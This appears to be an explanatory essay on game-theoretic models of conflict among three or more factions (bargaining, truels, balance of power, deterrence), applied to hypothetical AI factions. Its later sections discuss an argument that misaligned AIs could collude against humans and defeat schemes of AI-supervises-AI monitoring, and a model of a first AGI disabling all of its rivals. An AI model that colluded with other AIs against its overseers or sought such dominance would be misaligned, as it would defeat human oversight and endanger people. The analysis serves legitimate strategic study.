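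Two of three equal rulers may attack the third even though they expect to fight each other afterwards. When *m* is 2, they have an 80 per cent chance of beating the third ruler and then an even chance against each other. Each attacker therefore has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with everything, which is better on average than a guaranteed one-third share.

Rulers of unequal strength have more reason to hesitate before joining an attack. Suppose three rulers have 20, 32 and 48 per cent of the total strength. If the weakest joined the middle one against the strongest, the pair would win 54 per cent of the time, but the weakest would then have only a 28 per cent chance of beating its partner. Its overall chance would be 15 per cent, less than the 20 per cent it already has. No pair can agree on an attack here. Polborn and Polborn still find that peace among three is rare, because one ruler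 may also start a fight alone.

The losses from war always help keep two factions at peace, but with three or more factions they can also encourage an attack. If war is so destructive that two factions would leave each other alone after defeating a third, each can trust the other more, which makes them readier to attack it.

### Paying off one group but not all of them

A settlement can also fail without any alliances. Ray's *Multiple Threats to Peace* (2010) models a society whose members all have the same information and can make binding payments to each other. Any group that shares a class, region or religion may rebel, and the rest of society then fights it as one side. Because fighting takes effort, some payment would always satisfy a particular group and leave everyone else better off than war would. But that payment has to come from people who belong to other groups, and those groups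 may rebel too.

When the prize is divisible wealth, such as oil revenue, small groups are the most likely to rebel. They would share the spoils among fewer people, so each member has more to gain and fights harder. Suppose the cost of effort rises with its square and war destroys nothing else. A group that makes up a fraction *m* of society (not the *m* of the contest formula) then wins with probability

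*p* = √*m* ÷ (√*m* + √(1 − *m*))

and after subtracting the cost of its effort, it expects (*p* + *p*²) ÷ 2 of the prize. The members of a group that makes up a tenth of society each put in three times as much effort as their opponents do. They win 25 per cent of the time and expect 15.6 per cent of the prize, so they would reject an equal division. Ray's threshold under these assumptions is a quarter: any smaller group would rather fight than accept an equal share.

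The table applies Ray's formula to a society divided into equal groups. Peace is impossible if the amounts the groups expect to win from war add up to more than there is to share, unless war would destroy enough of the prize to deter them.

| Number of equal groups | What each expects from rebelling | Total for all groups | Share war must destroy for peace to be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 88% | None |
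| 5 | 22% | 111% | 10% |
| 10 | 16% | 156% | 36% |
| 100 | 5% | 498% | 80% |

The groups do not have to include everyone. Ray writes that six separate groups of a tenth each are enough to make conflict inevitable. But by the formula, six groups would together need only 94 per cent of the prize, so it takes seven to make conflict inevitable.

Groups may also overlap, as class and religion do. Ray calls a collection of groups *balanced* if each group can be given a weight so that the weights of each person's groups add up to 1. If every group in a balanced collection is below the threshold size, no set of payments can satisfy them all. The three pairs in the empty-core example are also balanced, with a weight of one half each, but they threaten a settlement because two factions can overpower the third, not because they are small like Ray's groups.

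The last row of the table should probably not be taken literally for AI factions, because it requires a faction with a hundredth of the population to put in about ten times as much effort per member as its opponents. A faction whose machines already run at full capacity could not do that.

Ray gets the opposite result for public goods, which are worth as much to each person however many others share them. Suppose 60 per cent of a society speaks one language and 40 per cent speaks another. Each person values having their own language as the official one at 1. The society can adopt the majority's language and have each majority speaker pay 0.4 in compensation, which leaves everyone with 0.6. If the minority rebelled, it would win only 40 per cent of the time, because its members would have no more to gain than their opponents and so would fight no harder. Each member could expect less than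 0.4 from rebelling, even before counting the damage. Ray proves that a peaceful arrangement always exists for such goods if the opponents of every group also share a good of their own.

But a religious community may not accept any payment for living under another religion's laws. Ray therefore predicts lasting conflict over divisible wealth and public goods that money cannot replace. Disputes over goods for particular groups, such as schools and clinics, should be easier to settle.

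Ray's 2022 lecture *Beyond the Market* considers two sides that split a public budget evenly, with neither compensating the other. In that case, a group with more than about 70 per cent of the population does better by fighting for the whole budget. The lecture also presents data on 1,475 ethnic groups, counted separately in each country, from 1955 to 2006. Conflict was more strongly linked to oil for smaller groups and to a lack of political rights for larger ones. This fits the theory, though oil and political rights are only rough measures of what the groups were fighting over.

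### Three factions and one policy

Factions may also have to agree on a single policy that affects all of them. In Gallop's *More dangerous than dyads* (2016), the possible policies lie on a line, and each faction's loss is proportional to how far the actual policy is from its favourite. The winner of a war imposes its favourite, and fighting harms every faction that takes part. Each faction knows how strong the others are, what they want and how much fighting would harm them, and any agreement would hold.

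The game starts with an offer chosen solely to give peace the best chance. Each faction either accepts it or attacks one of the others. If only two end up fighting, the third can then join the war or stay out.

Suppose three equally strong civilisations share a star and must decide how much of its light to block. A wants to block none of it (0), B half (0.5) and C all of it (1), and war would leave each of them worse off by *c*. If A attacks B and C stays out, the policy is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. A then expects to end up 0.25 from its preferred policy and to lose another *c* from the war, so it will reject any offer above 0.25 + *c*. C can attack B too, and by the same reasoning it will reject any offer below 0.75 − *c*. No offer satisfies both A and C if *c* is less than 0.25.

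Without B, A and C could settle on anything between 0.5 − *c* and 0.5 + *c*. B makes a settlement harder because A and C can each attack B, a moderate opponent, instead of the extreme one at the other end of the line. A war against B leaves that extreme faction with no say in the decision.

C may join the fight, though. If C lets A and B fight alone, it expects a policy 0.75 from its favourite. If it joins, each faction has a one-in-three chance of winning, and the expected distance falls to 0.5. C will therefore join if *c* is less than 0.25. If A foresees this, it expects to end up 0.5 from its favourite and lose *c* by fighting, so it will accept anything up to 0.5 + *c*. C will likewise accept anything down to 0.5 − *c*, so all three factions will again accept the midpoint.

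In this symmetric case the two thresholds are the same. Whenever the losses from war are low enough to tempt A and C to fight, they are also low enough for the third faction to join, so a settlement always exists.

When the factions are less alike, joining does not always make peace possible. In one of Gallop's examples, B wants a policy of 0.1 and is three times as strong as either A or C. War costs A and C 0.1 each and B 0.5. The table compares this example with the symmetric case and with a variation in which war costs C twice as much.

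| Case | Offers A accepts | Offers C accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, cost 0.1 each, nobody joins | Up to 0.35 | 0.65 or more | No settlement |
| Symmetric, cost 0.1 each, third faction may join | Up to 0.60 | 0.40 or more | Peace |
| Strong B, war costs C 0.1 | Up to 0.36 | 0.40 or more | War, possibly among all three |
| Strong B, war costs C 0.2 | Up to 0.175 | 0.30 or more | War between two |

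In the third row, if the offer is above 0.40, A attacks B and C joins in. If the offer is below 0.36, C attacks A, and B stays out because it would lose a lot by fighting.

The fourth row shows that a more destructive war can make peace harder to reach. C will concede more than before, but it will no longer join a war between A and B. A therefore has less to fear from attacking B and demands a much better offer. The gap between what A demands and what C will concede grows from 0.04 to 0.125.

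Gallop suggests that when no settlement could satisfy fully informed factions, peace might be possible only if a faction is mistaken about the others' strength or goals. In the third row, if A wrongly believed that C was 50% stronger than it really was, A would accept offers up to 0.43, and C would accept 0.40.

Gallop gives historical parallels for both outcomes. Because China expects the United States to join a war over Taiwan, it tolerates a policy on the island that it would otherwise reject. In 1982, by contrast, Israel wanted a friendly government in Lebanon, while Syria wanted Lebanon to remain its client. Syria could not deter an Israeli invasion but was willing to fight one.

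Gallop tested 6,888,000 combinations of goals, strengths and costs in the model. War broke out in 75,051 of them, or about 1.1 per cent. With two factions and the same assumptions, it would never break out. War was generally more common when the factions' favourite policies were far apart and when their strengths were similar. The 1.1 per cent depends on the range of values Gallop chose, so it is not an estimate of how often real factions would fight.

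Real disputes show a larger difference. Gallop reports that the probability of war was 0.15 in militarised disputes between more than two states and 0.02 in disputes between two. For disputes with exactly three, it was about 0.1. Some of this gap may arise because a dispute that is turning into a war tends to draw in other states. Wars involving more than two countries are common in any case, making up 40 per cent of the wars between 1823 and 2003 that caused over 1,000 casualties (Jackson and Nei, 2014, *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*).

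In the basic model, if all three factions fight, each fights alone. Gallop also tried giving two factions an extra advantage when they fight together. A small advantage changed little. A large one made war less likely, because a faction that started a war might face two enemies at once. However, the wars that did happen tended to involve more factions.

### Models in which three factions always settle

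Gallop also shows that the problem disappears when three factions are only dividing up goods. As in a war between two factions, the factions' expected gains from a war of all against all add up to less than the whole prize, so some division gives each of them more than it expects from fighting.

Ray's results seem to point the other way, since in them divisible wealth is a more dangerous prize than public goods. One reason is that Ray allows people to be compensated for a policy they dislike, while Gallop's factions can bargain only over the policy itself. If Gallop's factions could also make payments, then in the third row of the table they could set the policy at 0.38 and B could pay A and C slightly more than 0.02 each. A and C would then both prefer the deal to war. B would still have a value of nearly 0.68, more than the 0.5 it would expect if it stayed out while A and C fought.

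Gallop's model lets factions divide wealth without war because it assumes that they do not pool their strength to seize a prize and share it, and that a small faction cannot make up for its size by fighting harder. The empty-core example drops the first assumption, and Ray drops the second. So whether factions can divide the prize matters less than whether they can compensate each other and who can profit by attacking.

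When factions can form alliances, whether a stable settlement always exists depends on how stability is defined. *Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin 2014) models three sides of constant strength that have complete information and can form alliances. In the model, the threat of war determines who allies with whom, but war never happens. A stable arrangement always exists under the paper's definition of stability, but the core, the set of arrangements that no group of sides can improve on by acting together, can be empty.

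The core is a strict test because it rejects a division whenever some pair has a better plan, even if the third faction could break up that plan with a counter-offer. In the empty-core example, A might hesitate to plot with B for 0.45 each, because C could tempt B away and leave A with nothing. A more lenient test could ignore plans that a counter-offer would break up, and might then count the equal division as stable. Which test is more realistic depends on timing. The core is more realistic if A and B can attack before C hears of the plan, because C then has no chance to make a counter-offer.

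Timing also matters in Gallop's model, because the third faction can join a war only if it finds out before the war ends. Suppose A and B are close together and C is ten light years away. If the war will be over before C's fleet can arrive, A can ignore C. In the symmetric case with a cost of 0.1, A will then reject any offer above 0.35. C needs at least 0.4 even if it expects B to side with A, so distance alone would rule out every settlement.

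Some arrangements of three factions are no more dangerous than two separate disputes. In *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War*, Nakao (2020) considers a central state with one rival to the west and another to the east. The rivals are too far apart to fight each other. If the outcome in the west has no effect on the east, the central state can settle with each rival separately, and there is no war.

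Once the two fronts affect each other, war can spread. Suppose private information has already led to war in the west, where each side has an even chance of winning. The eastern state has a 50 per cent chance of beating the central state if it attacks now. Waiting would lower that chance to 30 per cent if the central state wins in the west, or raise it to 60 per cent if the central state loses. The average is only 45 per cent, so the eastern state attacks while the central state is still fighting in the west. Nakao sees this pattern in the Napoleonic Wars, when Russia challenged France while French troops were tied down in Spain.

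Krainin's peaceful result also depends on strength staying the same. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries whose strength changes unpredictably over time, partly in response to how much they consume. In this model, war is inevitable if the countries are patient enough, even with complete information, and it quickly spreads. When they are less patient, peace is easier to sustain if they are equally strong or if something preserves the inequalities between them. Gallop's simulations had more war among factions of similar strength, but those factions did not have to worry about their strength changing. Krainin and Wiseman find that adding more countries has no consistent effect on the chance of peace.

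## Alliances, bystanders and who gets eliminated

A third faction can make a settlement impossible, but it can also protect weaker factions, because whoever destroys a rival still has to face those who stayed out of the fight.

A puzzle about three gunfighters shows how much this can matter. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* traces it to a 1946 version in which the contestants shot at each other's balloons. Flitney and Abbott's *Quantum two and three person duels* begins with the ordinary version, in which Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob hits two times in three and Charles never misses. They take turns in that order until only one is left, and each may fire into the air instead of at an opponent.

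Alice does best to fire her first shot into the air. Bob and Charles then shoot at each other, because each is the other's most dangerous opponent. If she killed Bob instead, Charles would kill her. If she killed Charles, Bob would shoot next, and she would survive only one time in seven.

Bob hits Charles with probability 2/3, and Alice then has the first shot in a duel with Bob. She hits him with probability 1/3. With probability 2/3 × 1/3 both miss and the duel starts again, so her chance of winning it is 1/3 ÷ (1 − 2/9) = 3/7. If Bob misses Charles, Charles kills him and Alice gets one shot at Charles. Altogether she survives with probability

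2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63

| Alice's first shot | Alice survives | Bob survives | Charles survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 25/63 (40%) | 24/63 (38%) | 14/63 (22%) |
| At Charles | 59/189 (31%) | 102/189 (54%) | 28/189 (15%) |
| At Bob | 50/189 (26%) | 48/189 (25%) | 91/189 (48%) |

The firing order helps Alice here. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, remove that advantage by choosing the next shooter at random. Their three players hit 100, 80 and 50 per cent of the time. If they picked targets at random, their chances of surviving would be 43, 35 and 22 per cent, in proportion to their skill. When each picks the best target, which is the strongest opponent, the chances become 29, 35 and 36 per cent. With more players, all the others aim at the best marksman, who becomes even less likely to survive.

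Strength is still usually an advantage. When Amengual and Toral varied the skills of the two weaker players, the perfect shot was the most likely winner over a larger range of values than either of them. In a league of every possible trio, with random firing order, the best shots won most often.

The puzzle also leaves out much of what real factions can do. Amengual and Toral rule out pacts and assume that each player wants to be the only survivor. If the players were happy for everyone to live, they could all fire into the air. Even players who would rather be alone may hold their fire. Flitney and Abbott note that three players who never miss reach a stalemate if they have unlimited rounds, because whoever kills first becomes the remaining player's target.

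A gunfighter also gains no strength by killing, whereas an AI might by taking over a rival's computers. If a killer acquires the victim's accuracy when it is better than their own, Alice's chance of surviving is 1/3 whether she fires into the air or at Charles, so she no longer gains by waiting.

### Why others may keep a weak faction alive

The *balance of power* is the old idea that states join together against any state that threatens to dominate them. *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner 1986) and *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook 1986) turned it into formal models. Niou and Ordeshook developed theirs in a 1989 book with Gregory Rose. Van Belle (1998) notes in *Balance of Power and System Stability* that a system is stable in these models if every participant survives.

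In a simplified version, there are 100 units of resources, and any group with more than half of them can take everything from the rest without losses. A has 40 units, B has 35 and C has 25. A and B could attack C, but if A took more than 10 of C's units, it would have more than half of the total and could then take everything from B. So B will agree to the attack only if A ends up with no more than 50.

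C can do better by giving A 10 units immediately. A then has 50, the most it could have hoped for from the attack, while B has 35 and C keeps 15. B will not help A take more from C, because that would put A over half. B will not risk attacking C alone either, because A would need to seize only one unit from B to overpower everyone. Niou and Ordeshook distinguish a system in which every state's existence is secure from one in which every state's resources are secure. C's existence was secure from the beginning, but it had to give up 10 units to secure the rest of its resources.

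Wagner points out that C's gift to A works only if B cannot respond before C has handed it over. Otherwise B can make C a counter-offer, and the two can join against A. In Wagner's own game, players cannot make gifts, but C can fight one attacker and let the other absorb C's resources. If C resists only B, B has to change sides before A grows too strong. How much C keeps depends on how fast A absorbs C's units and how quickly B can redirect its forces. Wagner suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example.

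C survives because A and B cannot trust each other to share what they take. The three-faction example with an empty core looked much more dangerous because the attackers there could rely on each other to share. Wagner finds that states may become less secure as they get better at making binding agreements, and that conflicts of interest can make a system more stable. Machine factions that can read each other's code might therefore be more dangerous to a third party, since they could make such agreements. For example, A and B could bind themselves to divide C's units and stop at 50 each.

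### When nobody needs the weakest

A faction can be eliminated safely if no winning coalition needs it. In the 1989 model, a winning coalition needs a faction if the coalition has more than half of the resources with that faction and half or less without it. The table shows how a faction with 10 units fares in three worlds.

| Division of 100 units | Smallest winning groups | Does any of them need the faction with 10? |
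|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 10 | Any two of the factions with 30 | No |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40 + 30; 40 + 20; 30 + 20 + 10 | Yes |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | 45 + 25; 45 + 20; 45 + 10; 25 + 20 + 10 | Yes |

In the first world, the three large factions can divide the small one's resources equally without any of them coming close to half the total or losing an ally that could have changed the result of a war. The small faction can't save itself by offering its resources to one of them, because even all 10 of its units would not bring any large faction up to 50.

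In the third world, the faction with 45 units needs only one partner, so the smallest faction is as useful an ally as the one with 25 units. Krainin finds that a stronger ally makes threats against an outsider more effective but also demands a larger share of the gains, so the smallest faction may even be the more attractive partner.

Wagner finds that systems with two to five members can be stable, and that in one sense three is the safest number. The most stable peaceful divisions are unequal, whereas equality helped keep the peace in Krainin and Wiseman's model, where strength changes over time. The example with 50, 35 and 15 units may explain the difference. That division holds only while A has exactly half, because with one more unit A could conquer everyone.

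A faction with a strong defence can survive without allies. In Jackson and Nei's model, an attacking group wins only if its strength is more than γ times the defenders' strength. When γ is 2, two of three equal factions cannot defeat the third, even though it fights alone.

### What a bystander gains

War between two factions can benefit a third that stays out of it. Suppose A and B each have a strength of 40 and C has 20. If all three fought at once, the simplest contest formula, in which each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, would give A and B a 40 per cent chance each and C a 20 per cent chance. Now suppose A and B fight first, and the winner takes whatever strength is left on both sides before fighting C. If the first war destroys any of that strength, C's chance of winning rises above 20 per cent.

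| Share of A's and B's strength destroyed | Winner's strength | C's chance of final victory | A's chance of final victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 20% | 40% |
| 25% | 60 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 40 | 33% | 33% |
| 75% | 20 | 50% | 25% |

If A and B fight, any destruction helps C at their expense, so both have a reason to leave each other alone. But C has a reason to provoke a fight between them, perhaps by faking an attack by one on the other.

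The restraint is weaker when an advantage in strength is more decisive. If the parameter *m* in the contest formula is 2, A has a 44 per cent chance of winning a war of all three at once, but a 47 per cent chance if it can fight B first without any destruction. C's presence would then discourage A and B only if their war would destroy at least 29 per cent of their strength.

Outsiders can also gain when others form an alliance. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés, 2007) models identical players who first form groups and then spend resources fighting for a prize. Members of a large group spend less, because each would get only part of the prize and hopes the others will contribute instead. The table shows each faction's expected gain, net of spending, when three factions compete for a prize worth 100 and allies share it equally.

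| Arrangement | Each ally | Each faction outside |
|---|---|---|
| All three fight alone | – | 11 |
| Two ally, but each decides its own spending | 11 | 44 |
| Two ally and bind themselves to fight as one | 12.5 | 25 |
| All three share in peace | 33 | – |

A faction that left the peace would expect 44 instead of 33 if the other two stayed together, but only 11 if the whole agreement collapsed, so in the second case it stays. Sánchez-Pagés finds that only a war of each against all is stable in the first case, while universal peace can last in the second if members do not compete too fiercely over what they share. A treaty may therefore be safer if it ends for everyone as soon as anyone leaves, though a single mistaken accusation could then start a general war.

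Binding agreements also help here, although they can endanger the victim in Wagner's game. If the two remaining allies could commit to fighting as one, the faction that left would expect only 25 and would do better to stay. So it matters a great deal whether factions use these agreements to punish deserters or to divide up victims.

Some bystanders help the weaker side instead of waiting, as Britain did for centuries to maintain a balance of power in continental Europe. Such help may keep a faction alive but make the war much longer. *Intervention and Peace* (2017) argues that outside intervention prolonged the Vietnam War and the conflict between Israel and its Arab neighbours for decades, whereas conflicts without it, such as the American Civil War and the Second World War, typically end after about five years. These few cases are weak evidence, particularly since nearly every great power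 that might have intervened in the Second World War was already fighting in it.

### How other factions can cause a war

A third faction can also make an attack more attractive. In another of Nakao's two-front models, the central state's eastern enemy needs time to mobilise. The central state must keep part of its army in the west while its western enemy remains. Defeating that enemy quickly would let it move those troops east and demand more from the eastern enemy.

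Suppose the central state has a 50 per cent chance of winning in the east now. That would rise to 80 per cent after a victory in the west and fall to 30 per cent after a defeat. If it has a 70 per cent chance of winning in the west, its average chance in the east after a western war is 65 per cent. In the simplest version of Nakao's model, it attacks if

combined cost of the western war < 0.15 × *V* × λ

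where *V* is the value of what is at stake in the east and λ is the chance that the western war ends before talks in the east begin. Both sides' costs count because the central state can dictate terms in this model, so by attacking it gives up everything that peace would have saved. If *V* is 1 and the western war is sure to end quickly, the central state will accept a combined cost of up to 0.15. If there is only an even chance that it will end quickly, the limit is 0.075.

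Nakao compares this to 1914, when Germany hoped to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight. The gamble often fails. The central side won only three of the eight major two-front wars Nakao lists between 1526 and 1997.

A faction may also fight to win an ally. In the basic bargaining example, A and B both preferred a settlement to war if it gave A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the prize. Suppose a third faction, P, offers A an alliance worth 0.3 to A, but only if A proves its loyalty by fighting B. A will then refuse any settlement that gives it less than 0.8, but B will concede at most 0.75. If the alliance is worth more to A than 0.25, which is A and B's combined loss from fighting, no settlement is acceptable to both.

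*Fighting to Be Friends* shows that such a war can happen even when the prize can be divided, A and B know everything about each other, and neither has a commitment problem. The war happens because P is unsure whether A would desert it later. Fighting is a convincing signal because a faction that cared little about P's aims would gain less from the alliance. For the same reason, A may make concessions to P's friends that it would otherwise refuse.

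The paper's example of a war fought for this reason is China's intervention in Korea in 1950. Mao had wanted to avoid conflict with the United States, but Stalin doubted his commitment and treated the war as a test. American troops were also advancing towards China's border, so the hope of Soviet help was probably not China's only motive. The desire for an ally can also lead to peace. Australia had considered Japan its main threat and opposed its recovery, but in 1951 it accepted a generous peace treaty with Japan, largely to secure an alliance with the United States. An AI faction that could prove its loyalty by showing P its code would not need to fight to prove it.

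### Would AIs ally against people?

If AIs have different goals from people, they may also have different goals from each other. Some people therefore hope to play them off against one another, for example by having one AI supervise another and report any plot. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail. ("Misaligned" means that an AI's goals conflict with those of people.)

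*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* first gives two familiar reasons for such an alliance. Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' actions, and so coordinate without communicating. They might also inspect each other's code and plan to merge into a joint successor. People could not take part in either arrangement. They could not check whether the successor shared their values, and the AIs would have no reason to help them, since every extra party to the deal leaves less for the rest.

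But the essay argues that a simpler reason is enough: powerful rivals can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak. In its example, a tribe tries to exploit the hatred between two colonising nations by offering to lead one of them into a trap. The two nations meet many times before the tribe's next meeting with them, and each uses the offer to gain an advantage over the other. The target nation learns of the plan and makes a better offer than the tribe ever could.

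The history of colonisation only partly supports this. Colonisers divided other people's land among themselves, but they also fought each other alongside local allies. In North America, native nations used the rivalry between Britain and France to bargain with both, and lost much of that leverage when France was defeated in 1763. Fast communication also does not make promises binding, so the AIs might still quarrel over the spoils, as Wagner's attackers do.

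A commenter on the essay objects that AIs which partly share human values would form a natural coalition, with people's interests as its focal point. The others might then form their own coalition, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The objection assumes that some AIs share human values to a useful degree, whereas the essay assumes that none care about people at all.

Even if no AI cares about people, some may need them. Suppose people have 10 units of strength and three AIs have the other 90. If the AIs are equally strong, any two can defeat the third, and no winning coalition needs people. If the AIs have 45, 25 and 20, the strongest exactly matches the other two combined, so people can decide the outcome. They could do so however weak they were, as long as the two sides were evenly matched. But if the gap between the sides exceeded people's own strength, their support would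 no longer matter.

People might also be useful for what they control, such as chip factories, at least until machines could run those factories without them. Unlike Alice in the duel, people may not look harmless, because if they can build new AIs, every existing AI has a reason to want them disarmed.

### One powerful AI or many

In the *Polarity Problem* draft, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use an example to explain why they prefer many powerful AIs to one. Suppose each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If a single AGI defeated all the others, people would have about a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survived, about a tenth of them would be on people's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that even if most AGIs did not care about people, people might have influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

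An AI that protects people may be a less attractive ally, though. Suppose there are ten equally strong AGIs and any six can win together. Each would add the same strength to a coalition, but the one that shares human values will ask for people's safety as a condition of joining, and the other nine may accept less in return.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could become civilian casualties if the AGIs kept fighting. How much this matters depends on how likely people would be to survive in peace. Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving under a single AGI and a 5 per cent chance in a war among many. If they had a 50 per cent chance in peace among many AGIs, they would be safer with many unless the chance of war was above 89 per cent. If they had only a 12 per cent chance in peace, a 29 per cent chance of war would be enough to make a single AGI safer.

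Whether there would be many AGIs depends partly on timing. In the draft's simplest model, the first AGI tries to disable every possible rival permanently as soon as it can. It becomes the only power if

time to prepare an attack < second AGI's delay + time to prepare a defence

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second AGI is 15 days behind and a defence takes 3 days, the defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the second AGI is 60 days behind, its defence comes too late. In this model, the time the AGIs take to become capable of attacking or defending makes no difference if it is the same for both. In the draft's example of someone who expects the second AGI to be months behind and the preparations to take days, the chance of a single power is at least 92 per cent. More competing developers would shorten the delay between the AGIs and make an outcome with several powers more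 likely.

The model assumes that the first AGI loses nothing by attacking. If attacking could weaken it, it would have to consider which other rivals might soon catch up. A third AGI only a few days behind the second might be the one to gain from a fight between the first two.

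## Deterrence: making attack cost more than it gains

In the *Polarity Problem* draft, the first AGI attacks its rivals because it loses nothing by trying. *Deterrence* means discouraging an attack by making it cost more than it gains. In the simplest case, a faction holds back if

gain from attacking < chance of retaliation × harm from retaliation

where the attacker's own values determine the size of the gain and the harm. Suppose A would gain 20 by attacking B, and retaliation would cost A 100. A will hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20 per cent. Because A's beliefs are what count, a weapon that B keeps secret deters nobody.

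A must also expect to do better by holding back than by attacking. If A thinks B will attack tomorrow whatever A does, the threat of retaliation gives A little reason to wait.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the AI safety group the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two ways to deter an attack. *Denial* makes the attack likely to fail, while *punishment* makes the attacker worse off even if the attack succeeds. Suppose A can use 10 units of resources on an attack that has an even chance of winning 100, for an expected gain of 40. For denial, B could improve its defences until A's chance of winning fell below 10 per cent. For punishment, B could leave its defences as they are and threaten to answer any attack with 100 units of damage, which would deter A if it thought B was more than 40 per cent likely to follow through.

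MIRI notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But denial has to be nearly perfect when the prize is very large. If the prize were worth 10,000, B would have to reduce A's chance of winning to below 0.1 per cent.

### Surviving a surprise attack

A threat of punishment is empty if a surprise attack can destroy the weapons behind it. A faction has a *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate after absorbing such an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when striking first pays. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the victim, *D* the harm from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of the attack. The attacker gains on average only if it values victory at more than

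(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

Suppose B keeps its weapons at 100 sites, and a surprise attack by A would destroy each one with probability 0.95. If the sites' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, A would have to value victory at about 17,000 for a strike to be worthwhile.

Now suppose all the sites run the same software, and there is a 20 per cent chance that A has found a flaw that disables them all at once.

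| B's sites | Chance that none survives | A attacks if victory is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100, no shared weakness | 0.6% | 17,000 |
| 100, same software | 20.5% | 393 |
| 200, same software | 20.0% | 405 |
| 100, in two halves with different software | 6.8% | 1,380 |

Doubling the number of sites barely helps, because the same flaw would disable the new ones too. Using different software at half the sites reduces the danger by two-thirds, assuming A's chances of finding a flaw in each program are independent.

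B may also need more than one surviving site to do serious damage. If it needs at least three, A has a 12 per cent chance of escaping such damage even when the sites share no weakness.

Military hardware can take much longer to replace than software flaws take to repair. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest American missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI found a way to defeat them, the United States might be unable to replace them in time.

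*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts worry AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, while Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods. The paper adds that fear of a first strike, even if unfounded, could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

Defensive shields can also weaken deterrence. *Defensive weapons and star wars* (Giacomello and Lambertini, 2016) models two nuclear powers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each can punish the other for attacking. If both have shields that stop half of all weapons, the gain from a surprise attack falls by three quarters, because fewer weapons get through and the attacker has reason to fire fewer. The harm from punishment falls by the same proportion, so neither side is more or less tempted to attack. If only one side has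 a shield, that side has less to fear from punishment and is more tempted to strike.

### When defence looks like attack

A shield may frighten a rival even if its owner only wants to be safe. This is the *security dilemma*, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When no authority stands above states, what one does to protect itself often makes others less safe, so they arm in response, even if nobody wants a war. The dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defence, and when rivals can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

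The *offence-defence balance* is the amount of resources an attacker needs to overcome a given amount devoted to defence. One measure is Jackson and Nei's γ, the multiple of the defenders' strength that attackers must exceed to win. If γ is 3, two equally strong factions can both be safe. If γ is 0.5, each faction needs at least twice the other's strength to be safe. They can't both achieve this, so they may keep arming until they run out of resources.

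The more factions there are, the stronger the defensive advantage each needs to be safe from all the others combined. If the defensive advantage γ is 3, each of ten equal factions is safe from any three of the others, but not from four. It would be safe from all nine only if γ were at least 9.

The table shows how Jervis's two variables combine.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
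|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones | Peaceful factions race to arm and may strike first | Factions alarm each other, but all can be safe |
| Rivals can tell them apart | Peaceful factions can show their intentions, but may still need offensive weapons | Peaceful factions can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

AI factions may often be in the top row. A program that searches a faction's own software for flaws to repair can also search a rival's for flaws to exploit, and a data centre running it looks much the same from outside either way.

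In 2026, a writer on AI security argued that many powers could live in peace without a ruler if attacking were harder than defending. People who expect attackers to have the advantage often point out that a defender has to stop every attempt, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. But a large attack takes many steps, and the defender may need to notice only one of them. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of revealing the attacker, the chance of completing 20 steps unnoticed is 36 per cent, and the chance of completing 60 is 5 per cent. Bigger plots also tend to involve more people who could expose them.

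Deterrence works only if discovery leads to a punishment that outweighs the gain. A faction that can fail without being punished and try again has the advantage. Critics also doubt that deterrence would work against a superintelligence, which might prepare underground or in space, where rivals could not watch it, and then strike with a weapon that left nobody able to punish it.

### Many suspects and reluctant punishers

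When there are only two factions, the victim of an attack knows whom to blame. With ten, it may have nine suspects. Being innocent is then no guarantee of safety, so a faction deciding whether to attack has to compare its chance of being punished in each case:

gain from attacking < (chance of punishment if guilty − chance if innocent) × harm from punishment

Suppose a faction gains 20 from an attack and loses 100 if punished. If the victim would punish the real attacker 60 per cent of the time and any given innocent faction 10 per cent of the time, attacking adds 50 to a faction's expected losses, which is enough to deter it. If poorer evidence changes those chances to 30 and 15 per cent, attacking adds only 15, so the faction still gains by it. Punishing every suspect would not help, because a faction would be just as likely to be punished if it were innocent.

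A bystander that hopes to gain from a war may also fake evidence of who attacked, and Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI could make such deception easier. A second-strike capability also protects innocent suspects, because a victim whose forces could survive another attack has time to check the evidence, while one that might lose them within minutes may have to act on its first guess.

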